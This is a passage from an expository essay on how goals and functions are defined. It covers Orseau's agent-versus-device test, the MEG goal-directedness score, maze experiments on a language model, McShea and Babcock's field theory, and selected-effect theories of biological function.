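| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the shortest 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The wandering route to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one. It was longer, and the blue balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy approach was unlikely to come from simple reactions. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, though a casual observer might have thought it wanted to avoid walls.

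In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and changed course for another. If the model allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent description won overwhelmingly. If it required one goal throughout, the device description won by an even wider margin than with the circling triangle. The same movements therefore counted as goal-directed or not depending on what the observer assumed about goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge, and they subtitle their paper *A Relative Definition of Agency*. They chose the triangle's movements by hand, so these results show that the method agrees with intuition about simple cases, but do not test it on any system whose workings were in question.

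The contest deals with Shah's function by penalising length. In the general version of the theory, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down can start with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its initial probability. Recording one of four equally likely moves takes two bits. A utility function that lists the moves therefore starts out four times less probable for each move it lists. It gains back the same factor by predicting that move with certainty instead of one chance in four, so it never gets ahead of random guessing. "Go to the magenta balloon" is penalised for its length only once, and gains on random guessing with each further move it predicts correctly.

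Penalising length creates another problem, though, because a device description may include a general program that works out the best action for any goal. Describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most the length of that program, so the advantage of the agent description has a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising device descriptions for computing time as well. But agent descriptions receive no such penalty for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, although the factor of two does not follow from the theory. Their grid experiments avoided the issue because there were only four possible goals, none of which was a copy of the triangle's movements.

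Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting its internal states as beliefs and its actions as optimal given those beliefs, rather than asking which utility function best predicts its behaviour. This test gives a definite yes or no, but it requires access to the system's internal states, which a purely behavioural account tries to do without.

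### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is the randomness of a policy. MEG measures how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes left or right. The calculation has four steps.

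1. **Draw the causal model.** The cheese's position *S* affects the mouse's movement *D*, and the two together settle whether it gets the cheese, *T*.
2. **Propose a utility function.** Suppose *U* is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
3. **Work out what a mouse with that goal would do at each level of skill.** Many policies obtain the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A mouse might never miss on the right and succeed only 60 per cent of the time on the left. The method picks the most random policy at each level of success, because it assumes the least beyond the goal itself. Here that means succeeding 80 per cent of the time on either side.
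4. **Find the level of skill that best predicts the actual mouse, and subtract the score of a random guess.**

For a single decision, the policies in the third step all have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions *d′*. The number β stands for skill. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese more and more reliably. With *n* available actions, the score of a policy π is

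MEG = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/n)],

where E_π means the average over what the mouse actually does.

If a mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction assigns that choice a probability of 0.8, so exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8. This gives exp(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a uniform guess between left and right, it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, which is 0.19 lower.

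A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) ≈ 0.69, or ln 2, while one that chooses at random scores 0. These scores can be read as evidence that the mouse wants the cheese. Over ten trials, the perfect mouse's behaviour is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more probable if it wants the cheese than if it moves at random. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the behaviour is typically only about 7 times more probable.

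MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the score:

- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, changes nothing. This matters because +1 and −1 describe the same preference as +2 and −2. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 would rate the perfect mouse as more goal-directed towards the second pair than the first.
- The score is never negative. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, and a uniquely best policy reaches the maximum, which is the sum of ln *n* over all its decisions. Longer tasks can therefore give higher scores.
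- If nothing the system does can affect the utility, the score is 0.
- If a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the later outcome, provided that the observer may choose any utility function over each.

Under the first property, multiplying the utility function by −1 also leaves the score unchanged, so, oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that the observer can give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance, which seems a sensible fix.

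The last property applies to Wright's plankton if their movements affect their danger from predators only by changing the light around them. By this measure, the plankton are then at least as strongly directed at the light as at safety, which fits Wright's view of their goal.

Setting the score to 0 where the system can have no effect brings back the problem of the missing goal object. A person who hunts for a pin in a house without pins cannot affect whether she finds one, so she scores 0 for that goal unless the observer's model includes cases in which there is a pin. Someone trying to square the circle with ruler and compasses scores 0 whatever the model includes, because there are no cases in which success is possible. McGregor and colleagues' framework handles this problem better because the observer can attribute a belief in a world where success is possible, but that freedom also permits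 many other readings.

The score also doesn't exclude the marble. If the marble's direction is the "decision" and closeness to the bottom is the utility, the marble always rolls the right way, so it scores ln 2 at each step, just like the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues would classify the marble as a device, because its equation of motion is short and predicts its speed as well as its direction. MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal only with random guessing, and a goal can predict any orderly behaviour better than that. Solving the equilibrium problem by prediction therefore requires comparing the goal with a mechanical description.

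### Testing the score on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. At each move there is a 30 per cent chance that wind carries it one square further up. The goal square gives +10, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

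One experiment replaced a share of a good policy's moves with random ones. With 10 per cent of moves random, the score for the true reward was 2.4. At 50 per cent it was 0.20, and beyond 60 per cent it was close to zero. When a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy's behaviour, the corresponding scores were 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1. A likely reason for the gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is that the method assumes a fallible player makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies made mistakes just as often next to the cliff as anywhere else.

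In the other experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy at each size.

| Number of goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell by about half as the goal grew, though it rose slightly between three squares and four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The second column stayed high because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares therefore predicted the player's path better than the true reward did. On the predictive view, the narrower goal is the better attribution, even though the experimenters had worked out the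 policy from the true reward.

With one goal square, the search found no utility function that matched the true reward's score of 37.8. The search can thus stop at a utility function that is good but not the best, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the best possible score.

MacDermott and colleagues handle Shah's problem by making utility depend on states of the world, such as the square the player occupies, and not on the system's own actions. If a utility function can reward actions directly, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they think scoring a language model by the text it produces would be uninformative.

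A robot that runs clockwise round a block of four squares shows how this helps. A utility function can reward being on those squares, but going anticlockwise or back and forth would get the same utility. Two of the robot's four possible moves keep it on the block, so the goal predicts each move with a probability of one half. That gives a score of ln 2 per move, half the maximum of ln 4. Over a long run, no utility function that depends only on the current square can do better, because whatever it gains by favouring the clockwise move at one corner it loses at another. But if the observer also lets the utility depend on the time, the function can reward being on exactly the square where the robot was at each tick, which is Shah's function again. The repair works only if the observer keeps the list of variables short, and the score does not determine which variables belong on it.

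Another limitation is that the score measures prediction only in the circumstances where the system operates. Two policies that differ in a single early move might spend their time in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had proposed a definition in 2023 that isn't limited to those circumstances. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. For example, the mouse would turn round if the experimenters moved the cheese. This definition is close to the older idea of plasticity. MacDermott and colleagues object that it depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, so the same mouse can count as an agent in one model but not in another. But they concede that testing a system while changing the effects of its actions might help to separate its true goals from ones that merely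 correlate with them.

### Newer measures and language models

Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), judged the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness too hard to compute in realistic settings and proposed a different measure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Math for AI safety* raises the related worry that treating goals as utility functions assumes unlimited computing power, since an ideal maximiser updates its beliefs exactly and compares an exponentially large number of possible futures.

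A system may also have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. A beginner who loses every game of chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does, but would get a lower MEG score because the beginner's moves are much closer to random. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the system's abilities into account. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the main finding that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance and generalises across tasks.

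Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, by giving it a text map of a maze and asking it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They compared its moves with those of an optimal policy. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no obstacles to dense walls. The model chose optimal moves less often in larger and denser mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. One would expect this pattern from a system that was trying to reach the goal, because these changes don't make a maze any harder.

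A second set of mazes included a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves in these mazes, and three-quarters of them were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in matching mazes without a key, but with about a hundred runs of each kind, that gap could easily be chance.

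On the predictive view, these results suggest that "reach the goal square" describes the model's behaviour well, and that "reach the goal square, and collect keys if they are near" may describe it slightly better. Nobody asked the model to collect useless keys, but its instructions explained what keys and doors are for, so it may have been confused about the task instead of wanting keys. Arghal and colleagues think behaviour alone cannot characterise a system's goals, and they also examined the network's internal activity.

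### Doing without final causes

If a goal is a compact description of behaviour, the traditional objections to final causes no longer apply. The goal isn't a cause, so the future does not act on the present. Electrical signals move AlphaGo's pieces on the screen, and an observer can use the description "it wants to win" to predict which of countless possible patterns of signals will occur. The description doesn't require a life-force or a conscious mind, so it applies to a plant or a program as readily as to a person. Taylor had required an agent to have desires and beliefs before it could have a purpose. Dennett could accept this requirement and add that to have desires and beliefs is to be predictable in this way.

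Supporters of the approach disagree about how much it makes goals depend on the observer. McGregor and colleagues treat a goal as part of an optional perspective, and consider it a strength of their framework that one system can have many goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Dennett makes goals less dependent on the observer, since he holds that the pattern is real and that an observer who ignores it misses something.

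The kidney shows what the loss would be. A physiologist who says that the body keeps its blood at 90 per cent water adds no cause to the sensors, hormones and tubules. But if a surgeon replaced the kidneys with a machine that did the same job, the prediction that the blood will return to 90 per cent water would still hold, while most of what the physiologist knew about tubules would no longer apply to the patient. For Dennett, this predictive success is enough to make the goal real, and there is no further question of whether the body *truly* aims at it.

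## Goals as guidance from the surroundings

According to McShea and Babcock's field theory, everything that has a goal is steered by something larger that surrounds it. We can predict a young sunflower's movements fairly well by assuming it wants to face the sun, but that doesn't explain how the plant keeps up with the sun. McShea and Babcock reject Dennett's view that predictive success is enough to make a goal real. They also see no need to replace "teleology" with a more respectable word.

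### One model instead of two

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, trace the trouble with teleology to Aristotle's division between nature and craft. Few people object to his model for artifacts, in which a craftsman supplies the end, because everyone knows what it is to intend something. His model for natural things requires an inner nature that moves an acorn towards a future oak, and nobody has found one. Babcock and McShea conclude that Aristotle should have applied the artifact model to everything, whereas critics usually conclude that talk of ends in biology is a metaphor or a mistake. On Babcock and McShea's view, the source of direction is always external, but it need not be a person.

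Babcock and McShea point out that Aristotle had difficulties with his own division. He thought that in sexual reproduction the father's semen supplies the form and the mother's blood supplies the matter. But he also believed that shellfish arise spontaneously when earth, water and air combine at the right heat. No father passes on a form there, so no obvious inner nature directs the process. The Aristotle scholar James Lennox suggests that such a process could produce by accident what nature usually produces for a purpose, as when someone goes out for milk and happens to meet a friend who repays a debt. But such accidents have to be rare, and whole species of shellfish would depend on them happening all the time. Babcock and McShea would say that the surrounding conditions direct the materials. The example shows a difficulty in Aristotle's system, but it is not evidence for field theory,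 because shellfish do not really arise this way.

Babcock and McShea also think that Aristotle's division has led people to look inwards for explanations ever since. Nahas, by contrast, argues that twentieth-century behaviourists, cyberneticists and evolutionary biologists all adopted artifact models that blurred a real difference between organisms and machines.

### What a field is

A field is any physical structure that is larger than the things inside it and can influence at least some of them. The Earth's magnetic field, for example, guides certain sea turtles back to the beach where they hatched. The wall of a balloon is also a field for the gas inside it, as are the laws and customs around a person buying chewing gum.

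Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, test the definition on caribou, which move about the Arctic partly to escape mosquitoes. A single mosquito is much smaller than a caribou and can hardly be a field, but at the summer peak the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh about 96 million pounds, and they can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. Babcock and McShea accept a "mosquito field" because this population surrounds the herd, which drifts towards places where the insects are less dense, much as a cell follows a chemical gradient.

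They call the influence of a field on something inside it upper direction. Lateral direction occurs between things of similar size, as when one billiard ball hits another. Lateral causes often knock a thing off course, and upper direction brings it back, because the field is present wherever the thing has wandered. They use this to explain persistence and plasticity, which they treat as typical signs of a goal, not as a definition. The explanation also avoids backward causation. McShea writes in *Teleology* that the apparent magic of goal-directed systems involves space, not time. A turtle whose beach has washed away can still swim towards where it was, because the magnetic field is still there.

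Fields can lie inside other fields. A muscle cell lies within a muscle, which lies within a developing leg, which lies within an embryo, which lies within the mother. What counts as a field depends on the level in question. The cell is part of the machinery of the muscle, but it is a field for the molecules inside it.

### Guidance and mechanism

A homing torpedo needs its electronics, motor and rudder, but none of them contains information about where the ship is. That comes from the ship's sound, which spreads through the surrounding water. If a current drags the torpedo sideways, it can still use the sound to correct its course. Babcock and McShea call the machinery the mechanism and the sound the guidance, and hold that guidance always comes from a field. Similarly, a bacterium has a flagellum to propel it, but only the gradient of food in the water determines which way it should go.

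Experimenters have tested this by removing the field. Young sunflowers turn from east to west during the day, but Babcock and McShea report that the plants stop turning in greenhouses with a fixed light. Some dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line. The beetles became disoriented when researchers fitted them with shields that blocked their view of the sky.

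The sunflower has an internal daily clock, as Babcock and McShea acknowledge, and it turns back towards the east overnight, when there is no sun to follow. Some of its guidance must therefore come from within, at least for a few hours. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, can allow for this because they attribute daily rhythms to fields that arise inside an organism.

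The distinction between guidance and mechanism is useful, since an engineer could take a torpedo apart without learning where it would go. But the field doesn't determine the goal on its own. If the engineer reversed the connections to the rudder, the same sound would steer the torpedo away from the ship. Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves towards light when young and away from it later, because a gene has switched. They reply that there are two goal-directed systems here, with light directing the organism's movement and some field inside the organism probably directing the switch. Even so, the same light guides the organism in both phases, and the state of the mechanism determines whether the goal is to approach the light or escape it.

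### Genes

Babcock and McShea deny that genes guide development, even though genes seem the most likely inner source of direction in biology. They accept that genes are essential machinery and mostly determine whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat. But a cell in a growing backbone contains no map of the backbone, and its genes carry no information about what distant cells are doing. Instead, many cells secrete substances that together form gradients, called morphogenetic fields, across large parts of the embryo. In a fruit fly embryo, gradients of messenger RNA guide how the body divides into segments and where the head and limbs form.

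Babcock and McShea also argue from engineering that, without fields, every cell would need advance instructions for each movement and each change of type, and a single slip could ruin everything that followed. They compare this to an economy without prices or job advertisements, in which every person would need a complete programme of where to live, what work to do and what to buy. They think such an embryo is possible, but that real embryos do not work this way.

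The best evidence comes from the biologist Michael Levin's work on flatworms. If an experimenter cuts off a worm's head and tail and manipulates the electrical state of the remaining piece, the worm can grow a head at each end. If the experimenter cuts off both ends again, two heads grow back, although the worm's genes have not changed. The same genes can therefore produce two body plans, so something larger than a gene must determine which one develops. The difference between a monkey and a bat, however, is genetic. Fields may direct each cell to its place, but what an embryo becomes depends on both the fields and the genes.

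An Aristotelian could reply that a gradient inside an embryo is just the kind of inner nature Aristotle had in mind. Babcock and McShea answer that natural selection shaped the gradients, so the ultimate guidance comes from the species' surroundings. They quote the biologist Leigh Van Valen's claim that "evolution is the control of development by ecology". This answer is hard to reconcile with McShea's own reason for proposing fields. He says that selection explains where goal-directed systems come from but does not steer a migrating cell from moment to moment, so biologists also need a theory of how such systems work. The surroundings of an embryo's ancestors cannot correct a cell that goes astray today, whereas a gradient made by the embryo's own cells can.

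### Intentions

A person who goes out for bread also seems to direct herself from within. Babcock and McShea follow David Hume, who held that reasoning never moves anyone to act without a want, a preference or some other feeling. They propose that a want is a field and that conscious thought takes place inside it. The shopper hunts for her car keys and spends twenty minutes on the phone to a friend, but then her desire for bread brings her thoughts back to the bakery. The desire changes more slowly than her thoughts, just as a large system usually changes more slowly than the small things inside it.

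McShea and Babcock mean this literally. Some pattern in the brain, perhaps of neural activity, chemicals or electromagnetism, would have to enclose the circuits that control thought and movement. They call the proposal speculative and admit that it has no positive support from neurobiology. One common model treats voluntary action as a chain of causes from the front of the brain to the motor areas, in which nothing encloses anything else. Other researchers think that feelings involve networks spread widely through the brain. That would suit field theory better, although a widespread network need not surround the circuits it influences.

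Babcock and McShea argue that wants are guided externally too. The smell of a bakery or a newspaper advertisement can make people want bread, and a cut in mortgage rates can make them want a house. Fear of spiders is harder to explain this way, because researchers have observed signs of it in six-month-old babies. Babcock and McShea trace it to the morphogenetic fields that shaped the baby's brain and to the surroundings in which the species evolved.

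These examples show that wants have causes outside the person, which hardly anyone denies, but not that those causes go on guiding her. The sound of the ship corrects the torpedo's course all the way to the target. But a shopper who smelled the bakery at nine can set out for bread at noon, when the smell has gone, and take a detour if the road is closed. Her want, which is in her head, keeps her on course. The same is true of Perry's person hunting for a pin that isn't there. If wants are fields, the theory can explain why she keeps looking, but only by placing the guidance inside her.

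### Agency as internal control

Field theory does allow for guidance of this kind. In later work on the theory, "external" means external to the thing guided, which may be a small part of an organism. Babcock and McShea use this point to explain agency in *Agency as Internal Control*. When a field and the part it guides both belong to an organism, the organism is directing itself. The more of its direction comes from inside, the more agency it has.

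Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries the first one out although she is struggling to get back. The second swims out to escape noisy children, and her own wants control her muscles. They count both movements as goal-directed, but only the second as an exercise of agency. A rock falling down a well has almost no agency because no fields inside it direct its parts. A hurricane has some because its rotating air directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

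The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles. In a food gradient, its runs are longer where there is more food, so on average it moves towards the food. Without a gradient, it wanders aimlessly. Surprisingly, Babcock and McShea hold that the wandering bacterium has *more* agency, since nothing outside it is steering. On their view, a dung beetle with covered eyes also gains agency as it loses its way. They embrace this result, even though the bacterium with the most agency eventually starves, and say that organisms do best by giving up some of their agency to their surroundings. This is consistent, but it makes agency quite different from the ability to pursue goals well.

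### Running down and holding out

The rip current and the rock suggest that field theory attributes goals to too many things. García-Valdecasas (2025) makes this objection in *Living systems are targeted* and argues that the theory misses a distinction between terminal and targeted processes. Terminal processes follow the tendency towards greater entropy, or disorder, while targeted processes exploit that tendency to stay away from equilibrium, the state in which nothing further would change. Living things are targeted in this sense. They produce some of their own sources of guidance and direct themselves at their own continued existence as well as at things outside them.

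García-Valdecasas developed the distinction between terminal and targeted processes with the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) gives sugar dissolving in tea and frozen food thawing on a counter as examples of terminal processes, which stop when they can go no further. Putting on a coat in cold weather is targeted, because the wearer does work to slow a loss of heat that would otherwise continue. Stirring the tea is also targeted, even though it speeds up a terminal process, because the person stirring does work to change what would otherwise happen.

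Deacon and García-Valdecasas agree with Babcock and McShea that no part of an organism has a mysterious purpose of its own, but they argue that processes can supply each other's conditions. In their hypothetical "autogen", each process gets its conditions from outside itself but within the same system. One chemical reaction produces molecules that assemble into a shell, and the shell encloses the reaction's catalysts before they drift apart or use up their raw materials. If the shell breaks where raw materials are available, the reaction starts again and rebuilds it.

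McShea's list of papers on field theory ends in 2024, before the 2025 objection appeared. The closest thing to a direct answer is in *Agency as Internal Control*, where Babcock and McShea hope that their account of internal fields will remove the need for some criticisms, including those in the 2023 paper. The account answers the complaint that they ignore guidance inside organisms, but not the complaint about equilibrium, because the number of fields inside a thing doesn't show whether it is running down.

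McShea and Babcock still disagree with Deacon and García-Valdecasas about hurricanes. McShea and Babcock say that a hurricane has a goal because it stabilises itself after disturbances and generates parts, such as the eye wall, that help to maintain it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas classify self-organising processes of this kind as terminal, since they use up the energy differences that drive them. A refrigerator poses a difficulty for their distinction, because it does work to keep food colder than the kitchen, so resisting equilibrium is not unique to living things. They add that the work must ultimately benefit someone or something, in this case the refrigerator's owner, so the distinction doesn't rest on thermodynamics alone.

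### The marble again

Unlike Nagel, McShea and Babcock accept that the marble in the bowl has a goal, though only to a minimal degree. They think a concept can apply widely and still mark large differences. The marble involves one level of nesting, a solid object in a gravitational field, while a dung beetle has many, as well as separate systems for steering, finding mates, growing and repairing itself. They add that life arose from non-living matter, so anyone who restricts goals to living things must explain why goals and life appeared together.

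McShea and Babcock also deny that everything is goal-directed. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, holds that most, but not all, of the proposed causes of evolutionary trends imply a goal. In McShea and Babcock's examples, a mechanical watch that runs slow has no goal because nothing corrects it, whereas a watch that takes its time from a phone corrects itself. A thrown ball also has no goal, because it does not return to its path after a gust of wind. But the ball still reaches the ground, just as the rock reaches the bottom of the well. It lacks a goal only if we choose its original path as the goal to test for. So someone must pick out the goal before the theory can explain how the system pursues it.

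Counting levels doesn't separate the marble from living things either. Suppose the marble is hollow and contains a little syrup and a bead. The bowl guides the marble to its lowest point, and the marble's curved inner wall guides the bead to its own lowest point. McShea and Babcock's illustration of a bacterium in a food gradient has the same arrangement, with an outer field around something that contains another field and a part guided by it. They could reply that a real bacterium has many more such arrangements, but adding more beads would hardly bring the marble closer to having a goal. The John Templeton Foundation's description of a grant for this research, *purpose agency and field theory*, lists what counts as a directing field among the questions that need more work.

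The distinction between guidance and mechanism suggests a better way to exclude the marble. The sound only gives the torpedo information, and the torpedo's own motor and rudder turn it, whereas gravity pulls the marble directly. Babcock and McShea mention a related difference, that a mechanism can passively allow a field's guidance or actively carry it out, but they do not use it to decide which things have goals. If they did, they could exclude the marble, the rock and the swimmer's drift in the current. They would also have to give up the continuity they value between living and non-living things, and accept that having a goal depends on what is inside a system as well as what surrounds it.

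## Functions from past selection or from present causal role

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping seems to be what it is for. Theories of goals don't explain this difference directly, because they concern the behaviour of whole systems and a heart is only a part. Since the 1970s philosophers have offered two main explanations. One is that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped. The other is that pumping helps to explain something the body can do now.

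Both accounts came out of the failure of an earlier one. In 1959 the philosopher Carl Hempel considered the idea that circulating the blood is the heartbeat's function because the body needs circulation to work properly. He also expected the function to explain why the animal has a heart, in the sense that one could deduce the heart from the circulation. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out why this fails. If blood is circulating, it follows only that something is circulating it, which could be an artificial pump. Nagel tried to repair the deduction by treating the part as necessary for the effect. But a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from her blood, even though she could manage without it if her right kidney were healthy. Even a valid deduction would not be enough, because one can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow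 doesn't explain the height.

Larry Wright kept Hempel's question about why the part is there and answered it differently. Robert Cummins gave the question up.

### Wright's formula

In 1973 Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there. They are not there because they make a thumping sound, just as noses are not there because they hold up glasses. The formula also covers artifacts, such as the chair in Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), which exists because people chose to make things that are comfortable to sit on.

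The formula also attributes functions to some rocks. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes a small rock that holds up a larger one in a stream. If the small rock would otherwise wash away, it is there because it holds up the larger rock, and holding up the larger rock is a consequence of its being there, but nobody thinks this is the small rock's function.

Cummins gives an example of the opposite kind. A piece of stone falls from a ruined building, sticks in a mosaic floor and happens to cast a shadow like a sundial's. Local people then use it for centuries to tell the time. Telling the time is now its function, but the stone did not get there because it tells the time. Wright could reply that it is *still* there for that reason, if people would otherwise have cleared it away.

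The word "because" is a bigger problem for Wright's account than either stone example. Wright thought a heart could be there now because it is true now that hearts pump, and he denied that "hearts are there because they pump" is short for a statement about hearts in the past. Millikan (1989) objects in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that Wright never explains how one present fact could bring about another in this way. Cummins complains that this sense of "because" needs explaining as much as "function" does.

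### Effects that selection favoured

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander removed the mystery by putting the cause in the past. In Millikan's theory, an item can acquire a "proper function" in two ways. Stated roughly, they are:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items, and it exists partly because those earlier items did something with the properties it has inherited.
2. Some other device produced the item as its normal means of getting a result, and getting that result is a function of the device.

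A newborn's heart has its function in the first way, because her ancestors' hearts pumped and so kept them alive long enough to pass on the genes for building hearts. The rock in the stream is not a copy of earlier rocks that held things up, so it has no function. The second way covers new inventions. A can opener of an entirely new design is for opening cans even if it never opens one, because its inventor intended it to open them. Millikan thinks that intentions have proper functions too.

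Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines a trait's proper function in biology more briefly, as the effect for which natural selection selected it. The philosopher David Buller notes that, in the standard version, selection must have favoured the trait over alternatives because it had that effect. This requirement makes pumping, rather than thumping, the heart's function. Every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped, so selection preserved both effects. But a silent heart that pumped would have spread just as well, while one that thumped without pumping would have killed its owner.

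Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses the example of zebra stripes. Biting flies seem to avoid landing on stripes, so a function of the stripes is to deter flies. Suppose that, for this reason alone, striped zebras leave 5 per cent more offspring than plain ones, and that foals take after their parents. The ratio of striped to plain zebras after *n* generations is then

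r(n) = r(0) × 1.05ⁿ.

If 1 zebra in 100 has stripes at the start, about 99 in 100 have them after 190 generations. Zebras now have stripes because flies avoided earlier striped zebras, so an effect of stripes explains their presence without anything acting backwards in time. Stripes also entertain tourists, but that effect contributes nothing to the striped zebras' relative fitness of 1.05.

A trait doesn't have to become common to have a function. About 1 per cent of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females, and selection can keep a form at a low frequency when it is advantageous only while rare. Garson holds that the unusual features of these males have functions, because selection explains why the population contains any such males at all. In 2022 Joshua Christie and colleagues argued that selected effects explain little in such cases, where the same trait can help or harm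 depending on how common it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Okasha answered that the problem may be less severe if populations usually settle into a stable balance.

Cummins had already objected that selection never explains why an organism has the parts it has. A zebra has stripes because it inherited genes for them, and those genes first arose by mutation, regardless of what stripes might be good for. Selection only weeds out the less successful plans. This fairly describes a single zebra, but it doesn't affect the theory as Garson states it, because he wants to explain why there are striped zebras in the population today, and the flies are part of that explanation.

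Another objection is that William Harvey described the heart's function in 1616 without knowing about natural selection. Wright, Nagel and others concluded that "function" cannot mean "selected effect". Millikan replies that she is not reporting what people mean by the word. People likewise recognised gold for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is the element with atomic number 79. Neander prefers to defend the theory as an analysis of a concept, but Amundson and Lauder point out that this concept belongs to evolutionary biologists, which makes what Harvey meant irrelevant. Either reply answers the objection, though Millikan's commits her to more, because she must hold that history determines what a heart is, as atomic structure determines what gold is.

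### Traits without the right history

If functions come from past selection, the first useful version of a trait has no function. Tugby mentions a hypothetical man born with a mutant organ that protects him from viruses all his life. Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, thinks it natural to say that fighting viruses is the organ's function in this man. On the selected-effect theory, the protection is only a lucky accident. If his descendants inherit the organ and thrive because of it, their organs will eventually have a function that his lacked, although the organs may be exactly alike.

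Old traits with new uses are less of a problem. Feathers may first have spread because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped with flight. Bones may have begun as a store of minerals. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with flippers that probably evolved for something else. Godfrey-Smith and others proposed that only recent selection should count. If turtles with better digging flippers have left more young in recent generations, then digging is a function of the flippers, whatever they were originally for. By the same rule, the eyes of fish that have long lived in the dark no longer have the function of seeing. Critics complain that "recent" is vague, but many boundaries in biology are vague. However, no choice of period solves the case of the man with the mutant organ.

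Garson extends the theory in a different direction. A brain forms more connections between neurons than it keeps, and some last longer than others because of what they do. The connections don't reproduce, so Millikan's first condition does not apply to them. Garson thinks the restriction to things that reproduce is arbitrary. He defines a function of a trait as an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population, where differential retention means that some things outlast others. An infant that learns to cry more piercingly, because piercing cries bring its father, has acquired a behaviour with a new function. This kind of trial-and-error learning has an obvious parallel in the training of AI systems.

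He argues that whatever supports the older theory also supports his, even though his drops the requirement of copying. Both theories distinguish functions from accidents, explain why the trait is there, and allow a part to keep a function it can no longer perform.

Garson's theory may give functions to rocks again. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because of their hardness, but nobody would say that the hardness is *for* resisting erosion. Garson relies on the phrase "in a population" to exclude such cases, and he admits that his earlier explanation of that phrase created new puzzles. Perhaps the members of a population have to affect one another's chances of lasting, as competing neural connections do. That would exclude rocks that lie well apart, but not pebbles that grind against each other. Garson needs a stricter account of populations than this, whereas Millikan excludes all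 the rocks by requiring copies.

### The duplicate with no history

Millikan herself presents the most extreme case, in which scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart pumps, its eyes guide it around the room, and it scratches where it itches. But it was not copied from the person, nor did anything with a function produce it, so by Millikan's definition its heart is not for pumping, its eyes are not for seeing, and its scratching has no purpose. Schwartz traces this type of example to Boorse's 1976 thought experiment about "accidental animals".

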